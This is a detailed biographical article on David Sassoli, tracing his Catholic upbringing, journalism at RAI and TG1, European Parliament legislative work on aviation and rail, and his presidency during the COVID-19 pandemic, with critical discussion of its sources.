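# David Sassoli: from RAI journalist to President of the European Parliament

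## How did David Sassoli become a leading television journalist?

David Maria Sassoli (1956–2022) was an Italian journalist and politician. Born in Florence and raised largely in Rome, he began his career at newspapers and joined the public broadcaster RAI in 1992. He became well known across Italy as presenter of the 8 p.m. edition of TG1, the news programme of RAI's first channel. In 2009 he left journalism and won a seat in the European Parliament for the centre-left Partito Democratico. He served as one of the Parliament's vice-presidents from 2014 and as its President from July 2019 until his death on 11 January 2022.

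### RAI and the European Parliament

RAI has a separate newsroom for each of its three main channels, and Italian parties have long competed for influence over them. In the early 2000s a committee of both houses of parliament supervised RAI under a 1975 law and published its findings, for instance in the Commissione parlamentare di vigilanza Rai's *Relazione della Commissione parlamentare* (2003). The presidents of the two houses appointed the company's board (Reporters Without Borders, 2004), which chose the news directors. Journalists voted on a new director's plans and deputies, but the vote was not binding (l'Unità, 2002). A change of government therefore put every director's job in doubt, which is why VareseNews' *Mazza* (2006) portrayed the head of the second channel's news as in limbo.

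The European Parliament is the assembly of the European Union. Voters elect its members (MEPs) every five years, and the MEPs decide on most EU laws and the budget together with ministers from the national governments. The MEPs elect a President from among themselves to chair and represent the Parliament for two and a half years.

### A Catholic education in Rome

Journalism ran in the family. Sassoli's father, Domenico, worked for the Giornale del mattino in Florence, then moved to Rome to write for Il Popolo and edit La Discussione. Both belonged to the Christian Democrats, the Catholic party that sat in every Italian government from the late 1940s to the early 1990s. As Borsa (2022), in *David Sassoli. La forza di un sogno*, recounts, Domenico also moved among the Florentine Catholics around Giorgio La Pira, who had helped to write Italy's 1948 constitution and later became mayor of the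 city. The son heard about La Pira constantly at home, met him several times, and spoke about his legacy to the Florence city council in 2019. (Borsa, a journalist who knew Sassoli in Strasbourg and Brussels, writes as an admirer and does not present the book as a full biography.)

In Rome, Sassoli joined the Catholic scouts, attended the Virgilio secondary school and enrolled in political science at Sapienza. Sapienza University (2022) stated that he left the course before finishing it to work as a journalist, though some profiles wrongly call him a graduate.

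Sassoli got much of his education outside the university, in a circle of friends around Paolo Giuntella, a journalist ten years older than him. They called themselves "the bench", among other names, and sometimes met at the Giuntella family's country house in Capranica, north of Rome. Giuntella assigned them books and made them give papers on politics, the constitution and Christian faith. They read Jacques Maritain and Emmanuel Mounier, French Catholic philosophers whose followers looked for a path between communism and liberal individualism. Sassoli, then nineteen, was at Capranica discussing Mounier on the day in November 1975 when the writer and film-maker Pier Paolo Pasolini died. Giovanni Bachelet, another of the friends, remembered the group as non-Marxist without being anti-communist, which set it apart from the Maoists and other far-left students around it. Bachelet's father Vittorio,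 a jurist, was one of the older intellectuals who kept an eye on the circle. The Red Brigades, a far-left terrorist group, murdered him in 1980.

Sassoli was active in two associations that grew out of this milieu, the Lega Democratica and then the Rosa Bianca ("White Rose"). Their members described themselves as democratic Catholics, which meant that they defended a secular state and the constitution, wanted social reform and European integration, claimed the right to act in politics independently of the Church, and refused any alliance with the post-fascist right.

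The friends also campaigned. They supported Benigno Zaccagnini, who they thought could renew the Christian Democrats, and when he beat Arnaldo Forlani for the party leadership, Sassoli and Bachelet drove around Rome honking the car horn. In 1976 they put up posters for Giuntella, who ran for the city council and lost. Bachelet said they were not party members, although Borsa writes that Sassoli was briefly one of Rome's young Christian Democrats. His closeness to the party came into question a few years later.

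### Newspapers and the Scalzone affair

Sassoli first worked for Il Tempo, a Rome daily, and ASCA, a news agency with Christian Democrat leanings. In January 1985, aged 28 and almost unknown, he went to Paris to interview Italian militants who had fled there to escape terrorism charges. Outside the Beaubourg arts centre he came across one of them, Oreste Scalzone, talking to Gianni De Michelis, Italy's Socialist minister of labour. Scalzone had been a leader of Autonomia operaia, a far-left movement. An Italian court had convicted him of terrorist offences, but the conviction was not yet final. Sassoli wrote about the encounter for Famiglia Cristiana, a mass-circulation Catholic weekly. According to his account, the two men discussed an amnesty.

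The national dailies took up the story on 21 January, and it shook the government for about two weeks. The prime minister, the Socialist Bettino Craxi, led a five-party coalition that included the Christian Democrats. Il Popolo, the Christian Democrat daily for which Sassoli's father had worked, called De Michelis irresponsible. On 23 January the President of the Republic, Sandro Pertini, wrote to Craxi that the minister had a duty to resign. When la Repubblica revealed the letter, Craxi told reporters he had received nothing, but Pertini's office confirmed that evening that it had sent the letter.

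The Christian Democrats were divided. On 24 January, l'Unità (1985) reported that Forlani had sided with Craxi against his own party's leaders. Five days later, l'Unità (1985) quoted a party spokesman's warning that a prime minister could not close such cases by decree. But the Christian Democrats did not bring the government down, and De Michelis kept his post.

*Democristiani, cattolici e Chiesa negli anni di Craxi* (Acquaviva, Marchi and Pombeni, 2018) reprints several of the articles alongside a furious account by Gennaro Acquaviva, who had run Craxi's political office and publicly attacked Pertini's staff on Craxi's behalf. Acquaviva calls the affair a trap. He says Sassoli was a beginner looking for a job who was at home in the Christian Democrat headquarters. He also says the magazine held the story for almost three weeks to prepare it and never asked De Michelis for his side. De Michelis,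 the minister, maintained that he had run into an old acquaintance by chance and exchanged a few polite words.

Some of this criticism is fair. If the magazine had the story for that long, it had time to call the minister. Sassoli did come from a Christian Democrat household and had worked for the party's candidates. But none of this shows that he invented anything, and Acquaviva took sides in the quarrel he describes. De Michelis never denied the meeting, and Craxi defended it as accidental and insignificant. The real dispute is about the amnesty, where it is the reporter's word against the minister's.

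The report established Sassoli's reputation, and soon afterwards he joined the Rome office of Il Giorno, a Milan daily. He qualified as a professional journalist in 1986. In 1989 he travelled to Berlin at his own expense, and a photograph from the trip shows him taking a pickaxe to the Wall. He often recalled it later in life.

In the early 1990s, Sassoli mainly covered the parliamentary committees investigating the Mafia and the unsolved terrorist massacres of previous decades, spending long days at Palazzo San Macuto in Rome, where they met. Antonio Maria Mira, a colleague from that time, recalled that the subjects included the airliner lost near the island of Ustica in 1980, the secret Cold War network known as Gladio, and the revelations of the Mafia turncoat Tommaso Buscetta. Mira said the reporters there, several of them among the best investigative journalists in the country, shared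 information instead of competing for scoops.

### From TG3 to the 8 p.m. news

Sassoli moved into television in 1992, when he joined TG3, the news programme of RAI's third channel, as a correspondent. *Se c'è il Paradiso, Sassoli è già lì* (Vita, 2022) credits TG3's director, Sandro Curzi, with spotting him. Sassoli's knowledge of Mafia cases was useful that year, when Cosa Nostra killed the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. Prosecutors in Milan also opened the bribery investigations that would destroy the old governing parties.

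Sassoli also worked on *Il rosso e il nero* and *Tempo reale*, two of Michele Santoro's combative current-affairs programmes. He then moved to RAI's second channel to present two news magazines, *Cronaca in diretta* and *Prima*. By the time he joined TG1 in 1999, he had worked as a newspaper reporter, a television correspondent and a live presenter.

At TG1 he began as a special correspondent, then presented the lunchtime bulletin and later the main edition at 8 p.m. Most of his colleagues' descriptions of him there are tributes from the days after his death, and they agree about his manner. Elisa Anzaldo remembered him rushing into the studio seconds before eight, pulling on his jacket and greeting viewers as if asking permission to interrupt their dinner. Gianni Riotta, who later directed the programme, recalled him jokingly advising newcomers to wear rubber-soled shoes in the studio because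 they made no noise. Riotta took this to mean that the audience mattered more than the star.

### Articolo 21 and the dispute of 2004

Sassoli was active in union work throughout these years. He sat on his newsroom's elected committee and held posts in the union of RAI journalists. In 2002 he helped found Articolo 21, a press freedom association named after the article of the Italian constitution that protects free expression.

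Silvio Berlusconi, who owned RAI's main commercial rival, Mediaset, returned to office as prime minister in 2001. In January 2002 the head of RAI's first channel wanted to move the veteran journalist Enzo Biagi to a less visible slot, and l'Unità (2002) reported that a senator from Berlusconi's party had accused Biagi of prejudiced hostility to the government. That April Berlusconi publicly attacked Biagi and Santoro during a visit to Sofia, and both lost their programmes. Articolo 21 campaigned against such interventions, and Vita describes Sassoli's commitment to it as lasting.

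The argument reached TG1 itself in January 2004, when Daniela Tagliafico, a deputy director, wrote to the director, Clemente Mimun, that the programme lacked balance and asked him to relieve her of her post. More than forty journalists, including Sassoli, signed in her support. According to Natalia Lombardo's report in l'Unità on 27 January, they complained that TG1 played down bad news about the country and covered politics with a technique nicknamed the "sandwich", which placed one politician's words between those of others. The protest was finally prompted by a bulletin that interrupted a statement by the President of the Republic, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, with a reply from a member of the governing coalition.

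Mimun rejected all of it. He told the newsroom committee that his programme was entirely balanced and that its ratings proved he was doing the job properly. He refused to dismiss Tagliafico but said she could resign if she believed what she had written, and she did. Politicians on the right blamed a rule that predated him, under which the government, its parliamentary majority and the opposition each received a third of the political airtime. The centre-left replied that Mimun did not follow even that rule. Neither side gives a count of minutes in Lombardo's report, though one might have settled this part of the argument.

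In early February, Mimun called Sassoli and his fellow presenter Tiziana Ferrario "whited sepulchres", the Gospel's phrase for hypocrites, and attributed the protest to newsreaders afraid of losing prominence. Sassoli replied in an interview in l'Unità on 8 February. He said the journalists wanted the programme to include subjects and points of view that it had been leaving out, and that nobody wanted anyone thrown out. He recalled that the newsroom had backed Mimun's appointment by a very large majority, and argued that people who had been excellent professionals then could not all have become militants now.

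Maurizio Gasparri, the communications minister, defended Mimun. He said that RAI was more pluralist than before, and that TG1 was now winning the audience after regularly losing to Mediaset's news. Gasparri had a stake in the debate, because a broadcasting bill bearing his name would have let Berlusconi keep all three of his national channels. Ciampi had refused to sign the bill in December.

He added that the criticism came from a journalist whom RAI had once taken off the air. He was referring to September 2000, when TG1 broadcast a report by Sassoli on the sexual abuse of children in Russia. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Sassoli e Tajani, il loop del destino*, which draws partly on la Repubblica's coverage at the time, the directors of TG1 and TG3 resigned, Sassoli offered a resignation that did not last, and a Rome judge dismissed the criminal case against them about three years later.

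L'Unità, the source for this version of the 2004 dispute, was a left-wing paper hostile to Berlusconi, and its coverage was slanted. For example, Venturelli wrote that Mimun had not even tried to defend his impartiality, although Lombardo had quoted him doing so in the same newspaper twelve days earlier. But the protest did not follow party lines neatly. The newsroom committee, whose members included Anzaldo and Sassoli's old mentor Paolo Giuntella, pointed out that several signatories were not on the left and that some well-known left-wingers had not signed. The Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano, called Mimun's insults disconcerting.

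Borsa, whose book comes from a Catholic background, also records that Sassoli thought TG1 too accommodating towards the governing majority. His source is an interview Sassoli gave to Famiglia Cristiana, so he confirms what the complaint was but does not test whether it was justified. Ferrario (2022), in *Farewell My Friend David, EU Parliament's President in Love with Democratic Europe*, remembered "stormy seasons" and shared battles over complete and free information, but she was a party to the quarrel. Reporters Without Borders, from outside the newsroom, found that Berlusconi's office gave him enormous influence over RAI through its board. This makes political pressure on TG1 plausible but does not establish that Mimun's bulletins were slanted. The case against them rests mainly on testimony from the people who worked on them.

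That same year, journalists in Rome elected Sassoli to lead their union, Stampa Romana. He used the position to argue for better working conditions for younger colleagues and for keeping political parties out of public broadcasting.

### Deputy director of TG1

After the election of April 2006 brought the centre-left to power, RAI's board replaced Mimun with Riotta as director of TG1 on 13 September, as VareseNews' *Gianni Riotta nuovo direttore del Tg1* (2006) reported. Riotta made Sassoli a deputy director and put him in charge of the programme's longer reports, broadcast as *TV7* and *Speciale TG1*.

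Sources differ on the date of this promotion. *David-Maria Sassoli's Biography*, published by the S&D Group, his political group in the European Parliament, gives 2007, but November 2006 is probably correct. According to the Camera dei deputati's *Seguito dell'audizione del direttore del TG1*, the transcript of a hearing on 29 November 2006, Riotta told the committee that supervises RAI that he had appointed six deputy directors and that the board had approved his plan unanimously. The transcript does not prove that Sassoli was one of them, because the six are not named in the discussion. But Riotta regretted that all six were men and said that if he added a seventh it might be a woman, so he is unlikely to have brought in Sassoli as an extra deputy a few months later. Sassoli may have taken over the two programmes only in 2007, which would explain the later date.

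Sassoli had spent years objecting to political control of RAI, and he rose to its management after a change of political majority. There is no sign in the hearing or elsewhere that a party asked for him, and his fourteen years at RAI were enough to qualify him. Still, political influence over RAI had not ended under the new majority. In June 2006, l'Unità (2006) published an appeal by its editor, Antonio Padellaro, for the centre-left to change its attitude to RAI and not simply swap roles with the right. At the November hearing, one MP, Antonio Satta, complained that the parties were sharing out jobs more savagely than ever, and walked out.

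When Riotta left in 2009, l'Unità (2009) named two contenders for his job, one preferred by Berlusconi, who was prime minister again, and the other closer to Berlusconi's ally Gianfranco Fini. Sassoli left TG1 that spring to stand for the European Parliament.

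## How did he get from the newsroom to the presidency of the Parliament?

Sassoli agreed to stand in mid-April 2009, about seven weeks before the European election of 7 June. Dario Franceschini, secretary of the Partito Democratico (PD), had offered him first place on the party's list in Central Italy, one of Italy's five constituencies for European elections.

### A known face for the PD

In these elections Italians vote for a party's list and may also name up to three candidates on it. These preference votes decide which candidates take the party's seats, and a popular candidate can also draw voters to the list. Vittori (2009), in *Pd ed Europee Cofferati capolista nel Nord Ovest*, wrote that Berlusconi's party had it easier than the PD because only his face counted. The same was true of Italia dei Valori, the party of the former prosecutor Antonio Di Pietro. The PD, at about 27 per cent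 in the polls, had nobody comparable.

Both leaders were heading lists for the European Parliament, although the law barred them from combining a seat there with their offices in Italy. According to l'Unità's *Franceschini* (2009), the PD secretary accused them of betraying their voters, and Di Pietro replied that the head of a real opposition party had a duty to stand. In response, Franceschini looked for well-known people from outside party politics who would take up their seats. He chose Rita Borsellino, sister of the murdered judge Paolo Borsellino, for the islands. The jurist Stefano Rodotà and the oncologist Umberto Veronesi turned him down.

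Franceschini also faced a factional dispute in Central Italy. Goffredo Bettini, the right-hand man of the previous secretary, Walter Veltroni, expected to lead the list, but the PD's former Popolari, who came from the Christian Democrat tradition, wanted Silvia Costa. Bettini withdrew with a bitter letter to the newspaper Il Messaggero about factions and Franceschini's silence. Sassoli shared the Popolari's Catholic background but had not made his career in the party, and l'Unità wrote that his name satisfied more or less everyone. Borsa adds that Sassoli had the advantage of ties to Florence and Rome, the two largest cities in the constituency.

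In his acceptance letter, Sassoli said he was putting on "a new suit" because of the country's difficulties, the government's choices and the need to strengthen a party that still behaved like a stepchild of the twentieth century. He noted that he had accepted 21 years to the day after terrorists murdered his friend Roberto Ruffilli.

He left the TG1 newsroom with some regret, read up on the European Union and went to the party's meetings on its European programme. He hired a small staff, with Roberto Cuillo, a fellow journalist, handling the press. He also toured the constituency's towns and villages. On 8 May he attended the Rome launch of a new edition of a book by his old mentor Paolo Giuntella and Giuntella's father, for which he had written the preface. Borsa first met him there and noticed that everyone in the audience knew him from TG1.

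### Three elections

Sassoli won easily in 2009, with more than 400,000 preference votes. In Rome, Blitz Quotidiano put him at 158,810, not far behind Berlusconi's 176,345.

Some sources put Sassoli's preference votes across the whole constituency at 412,502, and others at 405,967. The higher figure is probably the interior ministry's, because it appeared in the press within days of the vote, when newspapers relied on the ministry's count. The lower one may go back to a mistake in Siena. Blitz Quotidiano reported that faulty transmission of data from there to Rome had removed about 100,000 votes from the record kept at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, which certifies the result. Half of them were PD votes, and the party briefly lost a seat in Central Italy before the court promised a correction. Such an error could explain the gap of 6,535 preferences, but this is only a guess,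 because the article does not mention Sassoli's own total.

He was re-elected twice, with fewer votes each time. He received about 206,000 preference votes in 2014, 60,000 of them in Rome, and 128,533 in 2019. His vote fell in 2014 even though the PD took 41 per cent of the national vote that year, which suggests that his television fame had won him many of his votes in 2009.

### Head of delegation and candidate for mayor

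The PD's members in Strasbourg joined the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, and Sassoli led the PD delegation from 2009 to 2014. A head of delegation speaks for one national party within a multinational group and tries to keep its members voting together. The S&D Group biography covers this job in one sentence, and much more is known about his attempt to return to Rome during the same term.

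In October 2012 Sassoli announced that he would run in the centre-left primary for mayor. Six candidates, five of them from the PD, ran in the vote on 7 April 2013. Ignazio Marino, a transplant surgeon and senator, won with 55 per cent to Sassoli's 28, by the figures usually given. The provisional count in FIRSTonline put Marino closer to 50 per cent and Sassoli more than 20 points behind. Paolo Gentiloni, a former communications minister, came third with about 15 per cent, even though Matteo Renzi, then mayor of Florence and a rising figure in the party, had endorsed him.

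Marino won at least twice as many votes as Sassoli in 11 of Rome's 15 districts, according to official results published by Blitz Quotidiano. Sassoli led only in the sixth, on the eastern outskirts, by 3,542 votes to 2,394. Marino went on to beat the sitting right-wing mayor, Gianni Alemanno, and Sassoli stayed in the European Parliament.

### The aviation file

Sassoli sat on the Parliament's transport committee, where he twice served as rapporteur on a major reform. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, the responsible committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts the committee's report, negotiates amendments with "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups and defends the text before the full Parliament. If the national ministers in the Council want something different, the rapporteur bargains with them and the Commission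 in closed meetings called trilogues.

The S&D Group biography lists among his files the Single European Sky, a long-running plan to make air traffic control, which followed national borders, work as one European system. But Marian-Jean Marinescu, a Romanian member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), handled the main law in the 2013 package, while Sassoli handled the companion proposal, on the powers of the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

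EASA's founding regulation overlapped with four earlier regulations on the Single Sky. The Commission wanted to remove the duplication and divide the work more clearly. It would handle economic regulation, EASA would draft and oversee technical rules, and Eurocontrol, a separate intergovernmental organisation, would focus on operations.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a note on the debate of 11 March, reports Sassoli as saying that everyone agreed on the technical changes and that the difficulties were about how to run the agency. He wanted safety to remain the agency's first priority and its executive director to report to the transport committee. He also argued that more centralised management would bring cheaper tickets, fewer delays and less pollution.

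The next day the Parliament backed his report by 614 votes to 56, with 8 abstentions, but the proposal never became law. *Aerodromes, air traffic management and air navigation services*, an entry on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, shows that the Commission withdrew it on 3 July 2018. This was probably because another reform, summarised in Parltrack's *Common rules in the field of civil aviation*, was about to replace the regulation that Sassoli's text would have amended. Marinescu's law also moved slowly, and Parltrack dates the Council's position on it to October 2024.

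### Vice-president and rail negotiator

On 1 July 2014, at the start of Sassoli's second term as an MEP, the Parliament elected him one of its 14 vice-presidents. He received 393 votes, the second-highest total among the S&D candidates. Vice-presidents chair sittings when the President is absent, and Sassoli was also responsible for Mediterranean policy, the budget and the Parliament's buildings.

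He also took over a rail law that was already half-way through the legislative process. It was part of the Fourth Railway Package, a set of six laws, three on technical standards and three on the market, that the Commission had proposed in January 2013. According to *Single European railway area*, a European Parliament summary of the proposal, rail carried only about 6 per cent of transport within the EU, and many countries kept their domestic passenger routes closed to competitors. In some of them, one group owned both the tracks and the trains, which gave it a reason to favour its own services over a newcomer's.

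The Commission proposed to open all domestic passenger routes from December 2019 and to make the companies that manage the tracks more independent. A group could keep both its track and train businesses, but only with strong safeguards. If the Commission could not confirm that these worked, other countries could restrict the group's trains on their own networks.

The first rapporteur was a Belgian Socialist, Saïd El Khadraoui. In February 2014 the Parliament adopted its position by 412 votes to 146, with 106 abstentions. According to Parltrack, MEPs accepted that tracks and trains could stay in one group, provided that the track manager decided independently on charges and on which trains ran when. They also wanted three things that the Commission had not asked for in this form:

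- a commitment from rail companies to respect collective agreements in the countries where they operate
- a Europe-wide system for information and through tickets by December 2019
- a proposal for a single European rail regulator

Many ministers doubted that competition was the best way to improve rail. They feared that private firms would take the profitable lines and leave the rest to the state. Most wanted to keep the right to award public service contracts without a tender, and a few thought each country should choose how to organise its own railways.

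Sassoli became rapporteur after the 2014 election, and the trilogues began in October 2015. The two sides reached a deal on 19 April 2016, after six rounds. It allowed governments to choose between separate companies and an integrated group. The strictest rules on independence covered only allocating train paths and setting track charges, though new financial rules were meant to stop public money for the tracks from subsidising trains that faced competition. New commercial services could start in December 2020, a year later than the Commission had proposed, and governments could limit them where they threatened the finances of a public service contract.

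Little remained of the Parliament's additions. Companies applying for a licence could not have convictions for serious offences connected with collective agreements, a weaker test than a promise to respect those agreements. The Commission would monitor the market for tickets and report by the end of 2022. National regulators gained powers and had to cooperate, but the deal created no European regulator. The Commission accepted the deal but regretted that it fell short of the original plan, and maintained that full separation was still the simplest way to treat newcomers fairly.

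Sassoli defended the resulting rail reform in Strasbourg on 12 December 2016, calling it probably the most important in the EU's history (transcript in European Parliament, *Relato integral dos debates*, 2016). He said that separation had been one of the most disputed points, and that the network and its maintenance would remain public while the services went out to tender. Dividends earned with public money, he said, would go to the state and not to a holding company.

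Critics attacked the deal from opposite directions. Izaskun Bilbao Barandica, speaking for the liberals, said the old monopolies had stopped it from going far enough. Curzio Maltese, an Italian on the left, said the negotiators had given up protections for workers that the Parliament had voted for in 2014. Even Sassoli's own group had reservations. Its spokesman, Bogusław Liberadzki, wanted a new operator to have to take on the previous one's staff. Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt agreement on controversial rail package* reported that the group decided late not to support the companion law on public service contracts.

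Maltese had a point about the text, since the 2014 position was stronger on collective agreements. But a rapporteur cannot impose the Parliament's wishes on governments, many of which had not wanted to open their markets. On 14 December MEPs voted 459 to 250 against a motion to reject Sassoli's directive, and it entered into force ten days later. Railway Gazette reported that the companion law made competitive tendering the norm for public service contracts by December 2023, with exceptions.

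### The vote of 3 July 2019

After the election of May 2019, the EU's heads of state or government, meeting as the European Council, spent three days dividing up the top posts. They nominated Ursula von der Leyen, a German from the EPP, as president of the Commission, a job the centre-left had wanted. The Independent reported that the leaders recommended a socialist as president of the Parliament in return. They also wanted someone from central or eastern Europe, because their other choices had left the region with little.

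The leaders could only recommend, and on 2 July the S&D group put forward Sassoli. It accepted the part of the package that favoured its political family but ignored the part about geography. Sassoli would be the seventh Italian to hold the office and the second in a row, after Antonio Tajani of Berlusconi's Forza Italia.

The EPP and the liberals of Renew Europe fielded no candidates, which helped him. In exchange, the presidency would pass to the EPP after two and a half years. In *Sassoli at the helm of the European Parliament*, the Italian Catholic news agency SIR expected it to go to Manfred Weber, the EPP group's leader. Sassoli told his own group in December 2021 that he would not seek a second term. SIR judged that the leaders' deal had partly influenced the vote, although everyone it spoke to in the corridors denied this.

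The ballot is secret, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. The European Parliament (2019) published these results:

| Candidate | Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sassoli | Socialists and Democrats | 325 | 345 |
| Jan Zahradil | Conservatives and Reformists | 162 | 160 |
| Ska Keller | Greens | 133 | 119 |
| Sira Rego | Left | 42 | 43 |
| Valid votes | | 662 | 667 |
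| Votes needed | | 332 | 334 |

Sassoli fell seven votes short of election in the first round and won in the second with eleven more than he needed. The three groups behind the agreement held well over 400 seats, so dozens of their members must have stayed away, spoiled their ballots or voted for someone else. Blank and invalid ballots fell from 73 to 37 between the rounds. Some of the MEPs who cast them in the first round may have voted for him in the second, but this cannot be checked because the ballot was secret.

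In Italy, President Sergio Mattarella congratulated Sassoli and called the result a recognition of his work in the European institutions. The news agency ANSA quoted Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister and leader of the anti-immigration League, as hoping that Sassoli would be balanced, even though Sassoli had spoken of a "health cordon" against the League and the populists. Salvini said this did not seem a very democratic approach for a president. The phrase refers to mainstream groups joining forces to keep nationalist parties out of parliamentary posts. Before the vote, Sassoli had told MEPs that the Parliament must be the home of European democracy and that all of them, whatever their views, should help to build it.

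## What did he do as President of the European Parliament?

A President of the European Parliament decides little alone, and Sassoli ran most of the Parliament's business with two bodies. The Bureau, made up of the President and the vice-presidents, handles the administration. The Conference of Presidents, where the President meets the political group leaders, sets the agenda. When the coronavirus reached Europe about eight months into his term, some decisions could not wait for either body to meet.

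### The first weeks of the pandemic

On the evening of 2 March 2020, Sassoli closed the Parliament to visitors for at least three weeks. He also cancelled 130 events that 6,000 to 7,000 people were expected to attend, according to The Parliament Magazine's *European Parliament suspends visitor access in bid to reduce spread of coronavirus* (2020). Committees and plenary sittings continued, and the Parliament told journalists they could still come in.

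Three days later he moved the following week's session from Strasbourg to Brussels. Agence Europe reported this as his own decision, and a spokesperson for his group told The Parliament Magazine that it was up to him. The group leaders then cut the session to a single day, 10 March. Sassoli missed it because he had spent the weekend in Italy and was working from his home in Brussels for 14 days as a precaution.

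In mid-March the Commission proposed three emergency laws to release €37 billion in EU funds, extend a disaster fund to health emergencies, and suspend the rule that made airlines fly empty planes to keep their airport slots. All three needed the Parliament's approval, but most MEPs could not safely travel, so Sassoli proposed holding an extraordinary session with remote voting on 26 March. The group leaders agreed on 19 March, and the Bureau changed the voting rules the next day. *Parliament to hold COVID-19 crisis plenary with remote voting* (Hutchinson, 2020) quotes him as saying that the virus could not stop democracy and that the Parliament was the only European institution elected by citizens.

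### Voting by email

Remote voting was simple but slow. Each MEP received a voting paper by email, printed it, filled in their name and vote, and signed it. They then scanned or photographed the paper and emailed it from their official address to a special mailbox, where staff counted the votes. Each proposal required separate votes on using the urgent procedure, on any amendments and on the final text (Del Monte, 2020, *Remote voting in the European Parliament and national parliaments*). Every vote was by roll call, so the public could see how each MEP had voted.

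*The remote voting between force majeure and procedural guarantees* (Circolo, 2020) reports that 687 of the 705 MEPs took part remotely. Sassoli sat in the chamber with von der Leyen, another commissioner and one speaker from each group. The investment law passed by 683 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, and the change to the disaster fund by 671 to 3, with 14 abstentions. The results came only at about 10.30 p.m., a delay that Agence Europe's *European Parliament almost unanimously votes on emergency measures to tackle COVID-19* attributes to the laborious procedure.

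Sassoli and the Bureau introduced remote voting quickly by comparison with most countries. Germany's Bundestag, for example, lowered its quorum, and the French chambers kept their requirement to vote in person or by proxy. But the Spanish and Romanian parliaments had remote voting earlier, so Eunews, an Italian news site on EU affairs, was wrong to call the European Parliament the first in the world to organise it in its obituary of Sassoli. Both houses of the Spanish parliament already allowed it for members who were pregnant, on parental leave or seriously ill, and used it widely in the first weeks of the pandemic. The Romanian parliament began using an online tool on 18 March, eight days before the vote in Brussels.

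### Was the vote valid?

The Parliament's Rules of Procedure did not provide for remote meetings or votes. MEPs could amend them, but Bodson (2020), in *Rethinking EU institutions' rules of procedure after COVID-19*, pointed out that this required a valid vote, which they could not hold remotely under the existing rules. The Bureau therefore relied on its power over internal organisation and on an existing rule that allowed electronic voting.

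Petri (2020), a lawyer and political adviser at the Parliament, argued in *Az Európai Parlament működése a koronavírus-járvány idején* that this was not enough. The Rules were written throughout for members who were physically present, and a third of them, or 235, had to be in the chamber for a quorum. Only MEPs could change the Rules, by a majority of all members, and the Bureau could not bypass them with a lower-ranking decision. On this view, anyone with standing could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul what the Parliament had adopted.

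Circolo shared some of these doubts and added that the Bureau had not published its decision. But he expected the Court to uphold the votes if a case arose, because it would weigh the procedural rules against public health and the need to keep the Parliament working. He thought this especially likely while MEPs dealt only with emergency laws. Bodson also noted that the Rules presume a quorum, which weakens Petri's point about the 235. Circolo's prediction seems more realistic, although his reasoning became less convincing as the Parliament returned to ordinary legislation and kept voting remotely.

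The democratic drawbacks are easier to establish. Bodson found that the online sessions had far fewer agenda items, votes and amendments than normal ones. The Parliament suspended short unscheduled speeches and members' questions to speakers, and he judged real debate "practically impossible". Vassallo (2024) is much more positive in *Le fatiche e le speranze dell'Europa. Le battaglie di David Sassoli*, a report on a seminar at Sapienza University. Vassallo calls remote voting a legal *forzatura*, a stretching of the rules, but credits it with letting the Parliament meet more often than its usual once a month. Both may be right, since a parliament can meet more often and discuss less each time. Bodson was writing in June 2020, when the system was only three months old.

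MEPs settled the matter for the future by rewriting their rules. In committee that September, László Trócsányi and eleven other Hungarian members tried to delete a sentence stating that the temporary measures had ensured that all votes were valid. Another amendment, also listed by Parltrack, would have required the President to seek a review by the Court. The committee's draft let the President declare emergency measures with the group leaders' agreement. In very urgent cases he could order some of them alone, but they would lapse after five days unless the leaders approved.

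The full Parliament adopted the new rules in December by 598 votes to 58, with 33 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments to the Rules of Procedure*, all 142 voting members of Sassoli's group and all 73 Italians who voted were in favour. The European Conservatives and Reformists cast more than half of the votes against.

### Empty buildings

With most MEPs and staff at home, the Parliament had unused offices and kitchens. In April 2020 Sassoli announced that it would open some of them to people in need. Samusocial, the city's emergency service, ran a shelter for about 100 homeless women in one of the Parliament's Brussels buildings. The kitchens prepared around 1,000 meals a day for homeless people and health workers. In Strasbourg, the Parliament made space for a coronavirus testing centre.

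Sassoli had been responsible for the Parliament's buildings as a vice-president. He promoted the scheme personally, but it also depended on the administration and the local authorities. It offered a hundred places, which was few for a city with several thousand homeless people.

### The dispute over Strasbourg

Under a protocol to the EU treaties, the Parliament has its seat in Strasbourg and must hold twelve monthly sessions there. Changing this requires the consent of every member state, including France. Many MEPs dislike the arrangement. Petri cites an EU Court of Auditors estimate that it costs €109 million a year, for buildings used on 42 days. France has defended it in court. In 2012, for instance, the Court of Justice annulled a calendar that scheduled two of the twelve sessions in the same week.

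The French government had reason to worry that the temporary move of sessions from Strasbourg to Brussels might become permanent. In August 2020 Clément Beaune, its minister for European affairs, pressed Sassoli to bring them back in September. On 8 September Sassoli decided to stay in Brussels because of the infection risk around Strasbourg. The French authorities had just classified the area as a red zone, which made it hard for the government to object on health grounds. Sassoli said he regretted the decision and wanted to return.

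MEPs returned to Strasbourg in June 2021, after the Parliament had missed well over a year of sessions there. Circolo had suggested that the Parliament could make up the missed sessions later, though he admitted that the protocol refers to monthly sessions. Sassoli had chosen the return date according to the state of the epidemic and had not accepted the French timetable.

### The budget and the recovery fund

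In 2020 the EU had to agree its budget for 2021 to 2027, and the pandemic added a second task. For the first time, the Commission would borrow on a large scale for all member states and pass the money on as grants and loans. This was NextGenerationEU. On 21 July, after four days of talks, the European Council settled on €750 billion for the fund, of which €390 billion was for grants, and about €1,074 billion for the ordinary budget. (Eunews gives €1.8 trillion for the fund alone, but that is the total of the two.)

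The Parliament could reject the seven-year budget but not amend it. Two days after the summit, MEPs passed a resolution refusing to accept the leaders' deal as it stood. They objected to cuts in research, health and student exchanges, and to a weakened link between EU money and the rule of law. Negotiations with the German government, which held the Council's rotating presidency, lasted until 10 November.

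| What the Parliament asked for | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| A recovery fund of €2 trillion (May 2020) | €750 billion, set by the national leaders |
| About €39 billion more for EU programmes (October 2020) | €16 billion, including €4 billion for research, €3.4 billion for health and €2.2 billion for Erasmus+ |
| New EU revenues to repay the debt | A timetable for proposing them |
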